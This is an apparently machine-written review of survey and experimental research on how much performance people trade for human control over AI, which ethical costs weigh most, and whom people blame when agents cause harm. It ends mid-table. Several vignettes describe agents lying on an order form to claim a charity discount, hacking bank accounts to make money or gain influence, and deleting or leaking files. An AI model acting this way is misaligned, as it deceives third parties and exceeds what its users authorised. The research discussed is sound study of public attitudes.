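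## How much performance will people give up to keep a human in charge?

How much performance people will give up depends heavily on the decision, and even the best estimates are rough. When American job seekers chose between hiring systems, they valued having a human decide about as much as a 19-percentage-point cut in the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected. British adults cared much more about profit than about having the final say over an investment, but when someone else was picking them a date, they cared more about the final say than about a better match. In a bargaining game played for real money, most people preferred AI help that left them in control, though they probably did not know this might cost them anything.

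### How a conjoint experiment works

Respondents to Quinnipiac University's survey could keep a doctor involved in reading their scans without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, by contrast, people must choose between options whose features vary at random. Researchers also use this method to study which rules people want for AI.

Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt applied it to recruitment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, from September 2026. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific. Each person made eight choices between two hiring systems, saying which they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied in six ways:

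- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI has let through, or a human who gets suggestions from the AI
- whether the system wrongly rejects about 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human will look again at a rejection (an appeal)
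- whether the system has an independent bias audit

In one pair, system A had the AI decide alone, gave no explanation, and wrongly rejected 10 percent. System B had a human decide and gave a meaningful explanation, but wrongly rejected 30 percent. The systems were otherwise the same. Someone who picks B accepts more errors, but a single choice can't show whether they did so for the human or the explanation.

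Across 15,352 such choices, respondents chose 32.0 percent of the systems in which AI decided alone and 60.4 percent of those in which AI made suggestions and a human decided. A computer set the features at random, so systems with a human decider were no more likely than the others to offer an explanation or a low error rate. The difference of 28.4 percentage points must therefore come from who decides, apart from chance. A regression that adjusts for small chance imbalances in the other features gives a difference of 28.7 points.

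This figure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the average change in the chance of an option being chosen when one of its features changes. As a formula,

AMCE = E[Y(human decides, X)] − E[Y(AI decides alone, X)],

where Y is 1 if the respondent picks the system and 0 if not, X stands for all the other features of both systems, and E is the average over respondents and over the random combinations of X.

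The method assumes that the systems' features are assigned at random. It also assumes that people would choose the same way in the eighth round as in the first, and that their choices don't depend on whether a system appears on the left or the right. Adjusting for round and position changed the hiring results by less than 0.1 points.

An AMCE averages effects across people, so it can be positive for a human decider even when most people prefer AI alone. For example, if a human decider lowered the chance of picking a system by 5 points for 60 percent of people and raised it by 60 points for the other 40 percent, the AMCE would be +21 points. Most respondents here probably did prefer a human, since about 77 percent chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. However, eight choices are too few to measure one person's preferences well.

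### From a human decider to percentage points of error

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 points, or about 1.43 points for each percentage point of error. Human involvement, averaged over its two forms, raised it by 27.2 points. Dividing one by the other gives

27.2 / 1.43 ≈ 19 percentage points of error.

So an AI that decides alone and wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants should be about as popular as a system that leaves the decision to a human and wrongly rejects 290. The same division works for the other features.

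| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen | Cut in wrongful rejections with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | +28.7 points | 20 points |
| AI screens first, human decides | +25.7 points | 18 points |
| Appeal | +15.6 points | 11 points |
| Opt-out | +12.9 points | 9 points |
| Explanation | +12.8 points | 9 points |
| Bias audit | +6.8 points | 5 points |

The conversion works only if each extra point of error lowers support by the same amount. This held almost exactly: raising the error rate from 10 to 20 percent lowered support by 14.3 points, and raising it from 20 to 30 percent lowered it by 14.2. A human decider must also add the same amount of support at every error rate, which was less true. The effect was about 29 points at the two lower error rates and 24 at the highest, so the answer could be anywhere from 17 to 20 points of error. The experiment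 doesn't show what would happen with a system that wrongly rejects 1 percent or 60 percent.

Even then, 19 points isn't how much a typical applicant would give up, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading comparisons of this kind as the trade-offs individuals would make. An even split between the two systems in the example could mean that most applicants find them about equally good, or that half insist on a human however accurate the AI is and the other half care only about accuracy. An employer would need to know which, because no improvement in the AI would win over applicants who insist on a human.

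Experience of AI hiring seems to make little difference to how much people value a human decider, since the three quarters of respondents who said an AI had evaluated them before valued one about as much as the rest did.

### Do applicants value appeals only because they fix mistakes?

An appeal lets a rejected applicant get a mistake corrected, but it may also make people feel that the employer respects them. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value them more when the system makes more mistakes.

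If appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at a 10 percent error rate and 15 at a 30 percent error rate. At 1.43 points of support per point of error, the support gained from offering appeals should rise from about 7 points to about 21. In the experiment, it rose by 0.1 points (90 percent confidence interval: −2.0 to +2.2).

The researchers decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points either way as negligible, and they required the whole interval to fall inside that range. This is a stricter test than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen just because a sample is small. The appeal, the opt-out and the audit all passed, as did the explanation in a separate analysis. Human involvement did not pass, but its value fell by 4.6 points as errors rose, when it should have risen if people valued it for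 correcting errors. Another standard statistical model, based on odds instead of percentage points, showed no clear fall.

Another result counts against error correction as the reason applicants want a human involved. A human can correct a wrongful rejection when AI only makes suggestions, but not when AI screens applicants first, because the human never sees the people it rejects. Yet applicants preferred the suggestion-only arrangement by only 3 points, and this gap hardly changed with the error rate.

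So applicants probably don't value procedure only because it corrects errors, but it is harder to tell whether they value it for its own sake. They may suspect that an employer whose system wrongly rejects 30 percent of good candidates won't run a decent appeal either. An appeal would then have more mistakes to fix but seem less likely to fix them, and the two effects could cancel out. Some applicants may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Others may have only counted how many features said "Available", which would also give an appeal the same value at every error rate. Appeals in the experiment also had no drawbacks, while real ones take time and may fail.

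*Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace* (Lünich, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint study in which around 2,800 German employees chose between AI systems for their workplace in May 2026. Their choices depended most on whether they could decide for themselves when to use the AI, and they clearly rejected mandatory use. Effects on workload and the need for training also mattered. The quality of the AI's output, monitoring and effects on social contacts mattered less.

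This ranking depends on how much each feature varied. If the systems ranged from voluntary to compulsory but their output quality varied only slightly, quality would look unimportant. The hiring experiment has the same limitation. If its error rates had ranged only from 10 to 15 percent, accuracy would have seemed to matter much less than having a human decide, even though each percentage point of error would have counted just as much.

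### Having the final say oneself

The human in the hiring experiment works for the employer, but someone using an agent is more likely to ask what it is worth to keep the decision for themselves. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) studied this question in three experiments on British adults.

In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each offered a return of 3 or 21 percent, set at random, and either left the final decision to the participant or moved the money automatically. The second experiment repeated this with £1 of real money. In the third, the algorithm or the expert picked a romantic date with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how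 far preferences moved towards the algorithm when it offered more.

| Decision | Algorithm gives the user the final say | Algorithm gives a better result |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Investing £1 | no significant effect | +2.0 |
| Finding a date | +1.7 | +1.3 |

If each point of return counted equally, keeping the final say over a hypothetical investment would be worth about 4 percentage points of return (0.5 / 2.4 × 18). For dating, it was worth more than the full 20-point difference in accuracy. A bad investment costs money, but letting someone else choose a date can also mean spending an evening with a person one might have turned down at a glance. The value of having the final say over a trip booked by an agent is probably somewhere in between, since anyone can compare two fares but people disagree about what makes a good hotel.

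The second experiment is too limited to support Schaap and Bosse's conclusion that control isn't important when real money is at stake. The higher return was worth only 18 pence more than the lower one, the investment was over within minutes, and the final say consisted of a buy button and an abort button. The published statistics also leave a margin of about 0.4 points around the effect of control, so a modest effect like the one in the first experiment could still exist.

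In the dating experiment, participants wanted the final say as much over a human expert as over an algorithm. Being able to overrule either one raised their preference for it by 1.7 points. When the expert and the algorithm offered the same thing, participants leaned only slightly towards the expert. So their wish for control had little to do with AI, and many would also refuse to let a human matchmaker choose for them.

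The abstract lists 841 participants, but the three reported samples add up to 631. The difference of 210 is the size of one more sample, so perhaps the researchers dropped a fourth experiment and forgot to update the total.

### Better service and less control

Citizens usually can't choose whether a public office uses AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react when one does. They showed 1,198 people in the UK short descriptions of how their country handles tax returns, welfare applications and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. Some read about human officials who were slow and sometimes made mistakes, while others read about an AI that did the work faster and more cheaply.

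The efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.50, as measured by their agreement with statements such as that anonymous forces make the decisions affecting their lives. The pattern held in all three areas. Making a service better evidently doesn't stop people from feeling that they have less say in it.

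Other participants read about the same benefits and then one of three problems: the state could no longer manage without the AI, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them. The sense of lost control rose to around 5.4 in each case, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent wanted the government to use less AI.

These larger effects are less surprising than they look, because the descriptions did more than mention a risk. In one, the tax office had laid off its auditors and then couldn't find the cause of systematic errors. Another called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Almost anyone would object to that, even if they didn't mind AI in a well-run office. The milder comparison between human officials and an efficient AI is more useful, although it also made the human officials sound rather inept.

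Participants in this experiment didn't have to choose between control and efficiency, so the results can't show how much efficiency people would give up to keep control. They do suggest that some people who accept efficient AI will still feel they have lost something.

### What people chose and what they earned

People may give up less in practice than hypothetical choices suggest. The job seekers were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5) than to agree that such employers have the right to decide this way (2.85).

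Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, paid 243 people according to how well they bargained. Participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, and could ignore the AI on any turn. The adviser recommended a move that the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. All three used the same model. Afterwards, participants said which kind they would want if they played again.

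| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Offers made with AI when it was available | Change in group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – | – |

The last column compares each group's gains with those of earlier groups without AI, which achieved 53.7 percent of the maximum possible gains. The most popular kind of help added almost nothing, while the delegate seemed to add a good deal. The difference between having access to the adviser and to the delegate is roughly 60 cents per player, compared with an average bonus of $4.50.

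Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the adviser as a control premium, which implies that people knowingly gave up earnings to keep control. Some participants did give control as their reason, and one liked the adviser because "I still have full control". But the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI outperformed human players, and participants couldn't easily discover this because they played only one game with each kind of help. Anyone who avoided the delegate because they thought it negotiated poorly was trying to earn more money. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think a general aversion to algorithms explains the pattern better.

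It is also unclear how much performance, if anything, people lose by keeping control. The delegate's 8.4-point gain is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once. In the games that offered a delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned more than those who did (21.8 versus 20.1 percent of the maximum). They may have already been better bargainers, or they may have benefited from good offers made by other players' delegates.

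Zhu and colleagues estimate that using the delegate raised a player's earnings by 4.3 points, but this looks too high. They divided the average gain from having access to the delegate, 2.8 points, by the share of players who used it, 65 percent. This works only if the other 35 percent gained nothing, but those players earned 3.9 points more than people in games without AI, while users earned only about 2.2 points more.

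The researchers attribute the delegate's advantage to people watering down good suggestions from the adviser or coach. The coach results give this some support, since only 30 percent of people changed their offer after its comments. But 71 percent of those who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged. Accepted trades made with the adviser's help were also worth nearly as much to the two traders as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29). The gap was larger for offers that players wrote without any AI, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Changing or ignoring the AI's suggestions can't directly explain that gap. Delay may also have hurt results with the adviser and coach, because the AI took about 10 seconds to answer and players had only 60 seconds per turn.

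A "control premium" may therefore explain why people liked the adviser, but the experiment doesn't measure one. Telling participants how much each kind of help earned on average, and then letting them choose one for a game with higher stakes, would come much closer to measuring it. Participants' use of the different kinds of help also differed less than their stated preferences. Only 19 percent wanted the delegate again, but when it was the only help available, participants let it make about half of their offers.

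Some people who turn down a capable AI may care more about contributing than about being in control. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people played a game with an AI partner, catching moving targets for a shared score. One partner ignored the human and went for whichever targets would earn it the most points. It produced the best or nearly the best team score, but people chose it over another partner only 20 to 23 percent of the time. They favoured partners whose scores were closer to their own, and how high either score was had no noteworthy effect on their choice.

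The popular partners left the human something useful to do, but they didn't give people any more authority, since none of the partners took orders. A partner that avoided the targets its human was likely to go for scored about as well with its human as the selfish one did, and people chose it more than 60 percent of the time. The adviser may have been popular for a similar reason, because players could still take part in the game by editing an offer.

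### How much better would an AI weapon or judge have to be?

Researchers could measure the premium more directly by asking people how much better an AI would have to be before they accepted it. Alex Chan of Harvard University and Melisa Kurtis of the University of Cologne registered an experiment that does this (*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They planned to survey 1,500 American adults about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. Half would consider an AI that acts entirely alone, and the other half would consider one whose every decision a human authorises or can override.

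Participants first choose between human decision-makers and an AI that gets equally good results. The AI's advantage then rises to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and for those who still refuse it, to 40, 50, 75 and 100 percent. A person's switching point is the advantage at which they first accept the AI, and anyone who refuses even at 100 percent is a never-switcher. The researchers run this test separately for performance, equal treatment (or, for weapons, the protection of civilians) and cost. They also ask how much worse the AI could be in one respect in return for being better in another.

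If the typical person accepted an AI judge with human oversight once it was 5 percent better than human judges, but accepted one acting alone only at 30 percent, that person would value oversight at 25 percentage points of improvement. Unlike the ratio from the hiring experiment, this method would also show how many people would reject an AI judge acting alone however much better it was. But seeing a list of rising numbers may lead respondents to think that a reasonable person gives in eventually.

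To see whether opponents will act on their answers, Chan and Kurtis set aside $100 for a group that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants get a bonus of 75 cents if they leave the donation alone, 50 cents if they raise or lower it by $50, and nothing if they double or cancel it. But the researchers will carry out only one randomly selected participant's choice. With 1,500 participants, giving up the whole bonus costs each of them an average of a twentieth of a cent, so the task is a weak test of what they would sacrifice.

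People can also let a computer choose at random. The researchers treat this as a sign of indifference because the expected bonus is the same, at 35 cents, but that holds only for someone who would otherwise pick at random. An indifferent person who wants the money should choose for themselves, leave the donation alone and take the 75 cents, so the task may make some indifferent people look as if they had an opinion.

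The registration scheduled the survey for the second half of May 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

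## Which ethical costs weigh most with people?

Dishonesty seems to weigh more with people than the other ethical costs that researchers have directly compared. When American adults had to choose between two ways an AI could behave, most preferred honesty to each of four other values. They also tend to reject uses of AI that strike them as dishonest or unnatural, even when the risk is low. They mind an agent revealing private information too, but less if it asks first. It is harder to say which of these costs people would accept for a large enough benefit, because most studies can't distinguish people who would require a large benefit from those who would refuse any benefit.

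### Five moral qualities

People can find AI unacceptable for reasons other than losing the final say. To identify them, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about 100 applications, from drafting office emails to deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each person judged 12 applications. They marked whether each one was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone, and whether it reduced accountability. Then they rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The researchers chose these five qualities from 12 candidates because they predicted acceptability best in a pilot survey.

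For each application, the researchers calculated the share of people who ticked each quality. They then used a regression to estimate each quality's weight, separately for personal uses and uses by organisations. The table shows the calculation for one personal use, an AI that makes financial decisions for its user, including buying and selling stocks.

| Quality | Share who ticked it | Weight | Effect on the score |
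|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 78% | −1.04 | −0.81 |
| Creates benefit | 42% | +2.72 | +1.14 |
| Dishonest | 15% | −1.16 | −0.17 |
| Unnatural | 11% | −1.59 | −0.17 |
| Reduces accountability | 28% | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Adding these effects to the starting value of 3.90 gives about 3.85, close to the actual average of 4.00. For an organisation that lets AI hire people without human review, the same method gives 2.72, compared with an actual average of 2.73. The largest deductions in that case are 1.34 points for being unnatural and 1.05 for risk.

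When the same number of people tick each concern, unnaturalness and dishonesty lower acceptance of an AI application more than risk does. This holds for both personal and organisational uses, though with only 40 applications of each kind, the differences could partly be chance. Risk can still lower acceptance more in total, as it does for stock trading, because many more people tick it. The pattern is reversed for using AI to make an online dating profile more attractive, which 84 percent called dishonest and only 19 percent called risky. Its acceptance score was 3.23, although 48 percent saw a benefit.

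"Unnatural" is the hardest of the five to interpret. Nearly everyone ticked it for a romantic relationship with a robot, and half did for AI hiring. Some may have meant that people should do the job, and others that the idea disturbed them. In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, 64 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. A company can make an agent safer or have it disclose that it is an AI, but it is less clear how to make it seem natural.

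Harm to the AI itself hardly seems to matter to people. Participants gave an acceptability rating of 5.24 to an organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, a full point higher than their rating for relying on AI to manage personal finances.

### How good are the predictions?

The two worked examples make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers used those same applications to calculate the weights. For a fairer test, they fitted a single model to 99 of the 100 applications, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every application. The predictions explained 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability. With only risk and benefit in the model, they explained 69.6 percent, so people consider more than practical consequences.

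However, the same people gave both sets of ratings within minutes. Someone who dislikes robot teachers may call them risky and unnatural to justify that dislike. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality separately among people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, then weighted the two groups equally. The qualities then explained 46.6 percent. This check may overcorrect, since the few people who accept AI control of nuclear weapons would supply half of that application's measure. The true figure is probably between the original and adjusted ones.

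Critics and supporters mostly agreed on which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but barely on which were beneficial (0.20). Benefit carries the most weight for personal uses, though some of that weight may reflect people seeing benefits in whatever they already like.

The model also predicts average ratings much better than it could predict one person's rating. Differences between applications account for only 37 percent of the variation in individual ratings. The rest comes from differences between people and from chance.

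### Choosing between two values

People who tick several concerns in a survey don't have to decide which matters more. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,789 American adults to choose between pairs of values drawn from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Autonomy here means the user's freedom to decide, not how much an agent may do alone.

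The researchers wrote one scenario for each of the ten possible pairs of five values. In one, a user who has had a bad day at work asks an AI to help write a resignation letter, effective immediately. The user has little saved and no other job lined up, but says the decision is final. The AI can write the letter straight away, which the researchers count as autonomy. Or it can first go through the user's savings, health insurance and alternatives such as a leave of absence, and then write whatever the user wants, which they count as helpfulness. Among people who answered consistently, 64 percent chose helpfulness. The researchers also gave the scenario to 23 AI models, which chose helpfulness 98 percent of the time, so the models almost never chose the response that about a third of these people preferred.

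Participants answered all ten scenarios and then saw them again with the options' positions swapped. Someone who always picked the option on the left would contradict themselves every time, and someone choosing at random would be consistent half the time. The 1,649 people in the analysis were consistent on 79 percent of pairs, as they would be if they had a firm preference on 58 percent and guessed on the rest (0.58 + 0.42 / 2 = 0.79). Some may also have remembered their first answers, since the survey typically took 14 minutes. But the contradictions don't look careless, because people took nine seconds longer on those pairs than on consistent ones.

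To build a person's profile, Mitic and colleagues discard the contradictory pairs and count the rest as wins. The weight of a value is its share of that person's wins:

weight of value k = wins for k / wins for all five values.

Suppose someone answers eight pairs consistently and chooses honesty three times, safety and autonomy twice each, helpfulness once and equity never. Honesty then has a weight of 37.5 percent, safety and autonomy 25 percent each, helpfulness 12.5 percent and equity zero.

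Most people don't seem to have a ranking, even though these results look like one. For instance, many chose safety over honesty and honesty over autonomy, but autonomy over safety. Of the 504 people who were consistent on all ten pairs, only 23 percent made choices that fit a single order from first to fifth. Random choices would fit one 12 percent of the time.

The table gives two ways of ranking the values across the whole sample. The middle column averages each value's results against the other four.

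| Value | Average share of choices won | People who put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 61% | 22.6% |
| Safety | 52% | 32.6% |
| Autonomy (the user's) | 51% | 19.2% |
| Helpfulness | 47% | 18.1% |
| Equity | 40% | 7.6% |

Safety ranked first for the most people, but this result is doubtful because some of those first places were ties. Each person had at most ten wins to divide among the values, so any value in the lead was ahead by at least 10 percentage points. Among people counted as putting safety first, its average lead was only 7.9 points, so at least a fifth of them must have had safety tied with another value. The paper gives no rule for ties. If they went to whichever value came first in the researchers' list, safety would have gained the most and equity, which comes last, the least. The average leads fit this explanation, rising from about 8 points for safety and helpfulness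 to 20 for equity.

Honesty's position is more secure because it beat all four other values, though it beat safety only narrowly (53 to 47 percent). Truthfulness also came first in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), where 49 percent of respondents asked for it, more than twice the share for any other value.

The ranking's weakness is that it compares each pair of values in only one scenario. Honesty beat safety when a journalist wanted to check whether a drug company had hidden trial data, but it might have lost if the truth had put someone in immediate danger. Equity lost most heavily, by about three to one, in a scenario about whether a satirical sketch could exaggerate stereotypes of men, and it might well have done better in one about pay.

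People disagreed a good deal within each scenario. The largest majority in any of the ten scenarios was 74 percent, and in six it was below 58 percent. Political identity hardly predicted which value someone put first (Cramér's V = 0.05), although progressives gave equity somewhat more weight.

Eom and colleagues asked Americans which five principles from a list should guide AI research and development. Respondents prioritised values such as safety, transparency and accountability. They could choose both safety and transparency, so their answers don't show which they would give up if the two conflicted.

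### Privacy and the agent that asks

Neither study treated privacy as a separate quality or value, although agents often need personal information to be useful. Eriksson's participants did judge one trade-off of this kind, letting AI track all of a person's actions in return for better personal help. It scored 4.00, and 61 percent called it risky while 56 percent saw a benefit.

In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent has someone's real secrets. They gave 450 American adults an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat, either a weekly work update or a discussion of a family trip. AI also played the colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, participants supplied three ordinary facts about themselves and three they didn't want the others in the chat to know, such as a difficulty at work.

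The experiment combined three levels of personal data with three levels of autonomy, making nine groups of 50. Depending on the group, the agent knew all six facts, only the ordinary ones, or none. It needed approval for every message, sent messages alone but stopped to ask when a detector flagged something sensitive (which the researchers call intermediate autonomy), or sent everything alone. When the agent knew all six facts, it put at least one private fact into a message for every participant.

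Afterwards, people rated their privacy concern on a seven-point scale. The table shows how each group differed from the top-left group, after adjusting for factors such as age and education.

| What the agent knew | User approves every message | Agent asks only about sensitive messages | Agent sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary facts only | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
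| Nothing personal | −2.1 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

When people approved every message, an agent that knew everything caused 2.1 points more concern than one that knew nothing. When the agent had intermediate autonomy, the difference was about 0.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much control people felt they had. People who approved every message felt less in control when they saw their secrets in the drafts, even though they could delete anything. When the agent stopped only for sensitive messages, people with the all-knowing agent felt more in control, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them. With only five messages to approve, tiredness was probably a small factor. Seeing the agent stop at the right moment may have reassured people that it could recognise a secret.

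A sense of control explains why concern fell by 0.8 points when the agent knew everything. But concern rose by 1.0 point when the agent knew nothing personal, which accounts for more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. An agent with no private information seldom has a reason to stop and ask, so for these people intermediate autonomy mostly meant that messages went out without their approval. Asking only at sensitive moments therefore seems to help when an agent holds private information, but may make people more uneasy when it doesn't.

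People weren't willing to accept leaks in exchange for a better-informed agent. Among those who approved every message, willingness to use the agent was about a point higher on a seven-point scale when it had no personal information than when it had all of it. An agent with only the ordinary facts did about as well as one with no personal information.

Approval also protected people less than one might expect. Of the 150 participants whose agent knew their secrets, 37 percent said afterwards that its messages had contained nothing sensitive. Of the 100 who could edit the messages, only 58 both noticed private information and removed some of it. With intermediate autonomy, 34 of 50 people noticed private information, little different from the 31 of 50 who noticed it when they approved everything. The detector also worked better in the experiment than it might in a real product, because the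 researchers replaced 11 people for whom it had missed private facts and given no correct warning.

### Costs people trade and costs they refuse

A traveller might let an AI booking agent share their home address for a $200 discount but refuse to let it lie to their employer about the trip, however large the discount. Sharing the address is a tradeable cost, which a large enough benefit can make up for, while the lie is a bar, which no benefit can outweigh.

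Eriksson's model can't identify costs that rule out a use whatever its benefits, because a regression of this kind treats every cost as something that enough benefit can offset. If 10 more people in 100 call a personal use dishonest, its predicted score falls by 0.12 points, and about 4 more people in 100 seeing a benefit would restore it. The model also includes how many people see a benefit but not how large the benefit is.

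Asking people to choose between pairs of values has a similar limitation. Someone who would never accept a dishonest AI would choose honesty in all four scenarios that included it, but so would someone who slightly preferred it each time. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to keep raising the stakes for the competing value and see who never switched, as Chan and Kurtis plan to do with AI judges and weapons. The privacy experiment measured average concern, which can fall even if some people would still refuse the agent whatever the terms.

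A simpler method is to ask people what would change their minds. In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition planner. Participants gave a reason, then completed a sentence saying when they would take the opposite view. Most named a condition, usually about how well the system worked, how people would use it or what it would do to society. Seven percent of the answers fell outside these categories, for example because the person wouldn't change their mind.

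Participants opposed development in about 29 percent of cases. Even if all of those 7 percent came from opponents, only about a quarter of the opposition would have been unconditional. In the moralization research, by contrast, most outright opponents rejected an application whatever its benefits. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because completing a sentence that ends in "if" prompts people to think of an exception, while a statement about opposing something regardless of its benefits encourages them to maintain their opposition.

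Mun and colleagues also used an AI model to sort people's reasons into arguments about costs and benefits and appeals to a rule or principle, such as the view that selling things by AI is immoral. Principles came up most often for an AI elementary school teacher, in 30 percent of answers, and people who appealed to them were more likely to oppose development. But people can allow exceptions to a principle, and some practical objections may be impossible to satisfy. For example, one participant objected that an AI "would not have human sympathy". That person might accept an AI that had it, but no improvement in speed, price or accuracy would win them over.

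## Whom do people hold responsible when an agent causes harm?

When people have to pick one party to blame for harm done by AI, they usually pick a company. Many also blame the AI, and about two thirds of Americans agree that generative AI should be held responsible for its decisions. People still blame the AI when they can blame its developer separately, so this is not just a loose way of blaming the company. People blame users much less if the users set an innocent goal and the AI found a harmful way to reach it. Some users may take advantage of this, since people cheat far more when they can give a machine a goal than when they have to spell out the cheating.

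### A discount for charities

A bakery owner tells an agent to find the cheapest flour supplier and place the order. One mill gives charities a discount, so the agent states on the order form that the bakery is a charity. The mill loses $2,000 before it finds out. The owner had given the agent no instructions about lying.

The agent comes from a company that sells purchasing software, which built it on another company's AI model. There is a case for blaming each party:

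- The owner, as the user, set the goal, kept the savings and could have checked the order.
- The developer of the model could have tested whether it lies to get a better price, and trained it not to.
- The software company, which deploys the agent, decided what it could do without approval and earns money from it.
- The agent used a lie when it could have looked for an honest saving.

The mill could also have asked for proof that the bakery was a charity.

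Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a contract signed by a human agent binds the company. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace accountable people with AI. By this argument, the bakery may be responsible as well as the software company. From the mill's perspective, the bakery sent the agent, and if a human buyer for the bakery had told the same lie, the bakery would normally owe the mill its money.

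### When the AI chooses the means

In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American participants read about a user who tells an AI to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. They rated how much the AI and the user were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. Among the first 50 participants, the average rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. A second study, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what.

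| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The bakery owner's situation is closest to the middle row. Ordering the hacking raised the user's blame by 37 points, but setting the goal made no difference. The user's blame score was 49 even when the AI had decided by itself to get money as a way of gaining influence. Some participants may have blamed the user for using such an AI at all, and others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

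People blame a human more than an AI for the same choice. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, the person's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made that decision.

People mostly blame the user less when the story includes other parties. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but participants judged the user less severely than when the story didn't mention a developer. Even describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, cut the user's blame from 50 to 28. The bakery owner might therefore be blamed less just because several companies and programs were involved between the instruction and the lie.

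### What does it mean to hold an AI responsible?

In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, 65 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, and 11 percent disagreed. A quarter agreed strongly, more than three times as many as for any of the seven other statements in the same list. Yet only 20 percent agreed that these systems can tell right from wrong. So at least 45 percent would hold AI responsible without agreeing that it can tell right from wrong, which people normally expect of someone they blame.

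These people may be confused, or they may have taken "responsible" to mean only that something caused the harm, as when faulty brakes are responsible for a crash. They may also have had the companies in mind, which the statement didn't mention. The phrase "its decisions" may have influenced them too. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports that describing a machine as acting leads readers to see it as a cause.

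*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all three possibilities. In the study, 199 American adults with degrees each acted as a juror in two cases, after a lesson on what counts as fault in law. In one case an AI deleted a business's files, and in another it leaked an unpublished manuscript that an editor had given it. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself.

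Thirty-six percent gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. Mistaken beliefs about machine minds don't seem to explain this, because people who blamed the AI more were hardly more likely to think that the AI systems they use can plan or have feelings (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, which could be due to chance).

In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, the AI's blame ratings did not fall when people could also blame the developer, so blaming the AI isn't just a way of blaming the company either. But participants could give every party a rating of 100, so blaming the AI didn't require blaming anyone else less. In Nguyen's study, where it did, participants assigned the AI no fault in three quarters of their judgments.

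If people who blame the AI are making a demand on companies, they should shift the AI's share of the blame to the company once they learn that an AI can't legally be at fault. Nguyen and colleagues told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people who had divided it identically in the manuscript case now gave very different answers.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
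|---|---|---|---|---|
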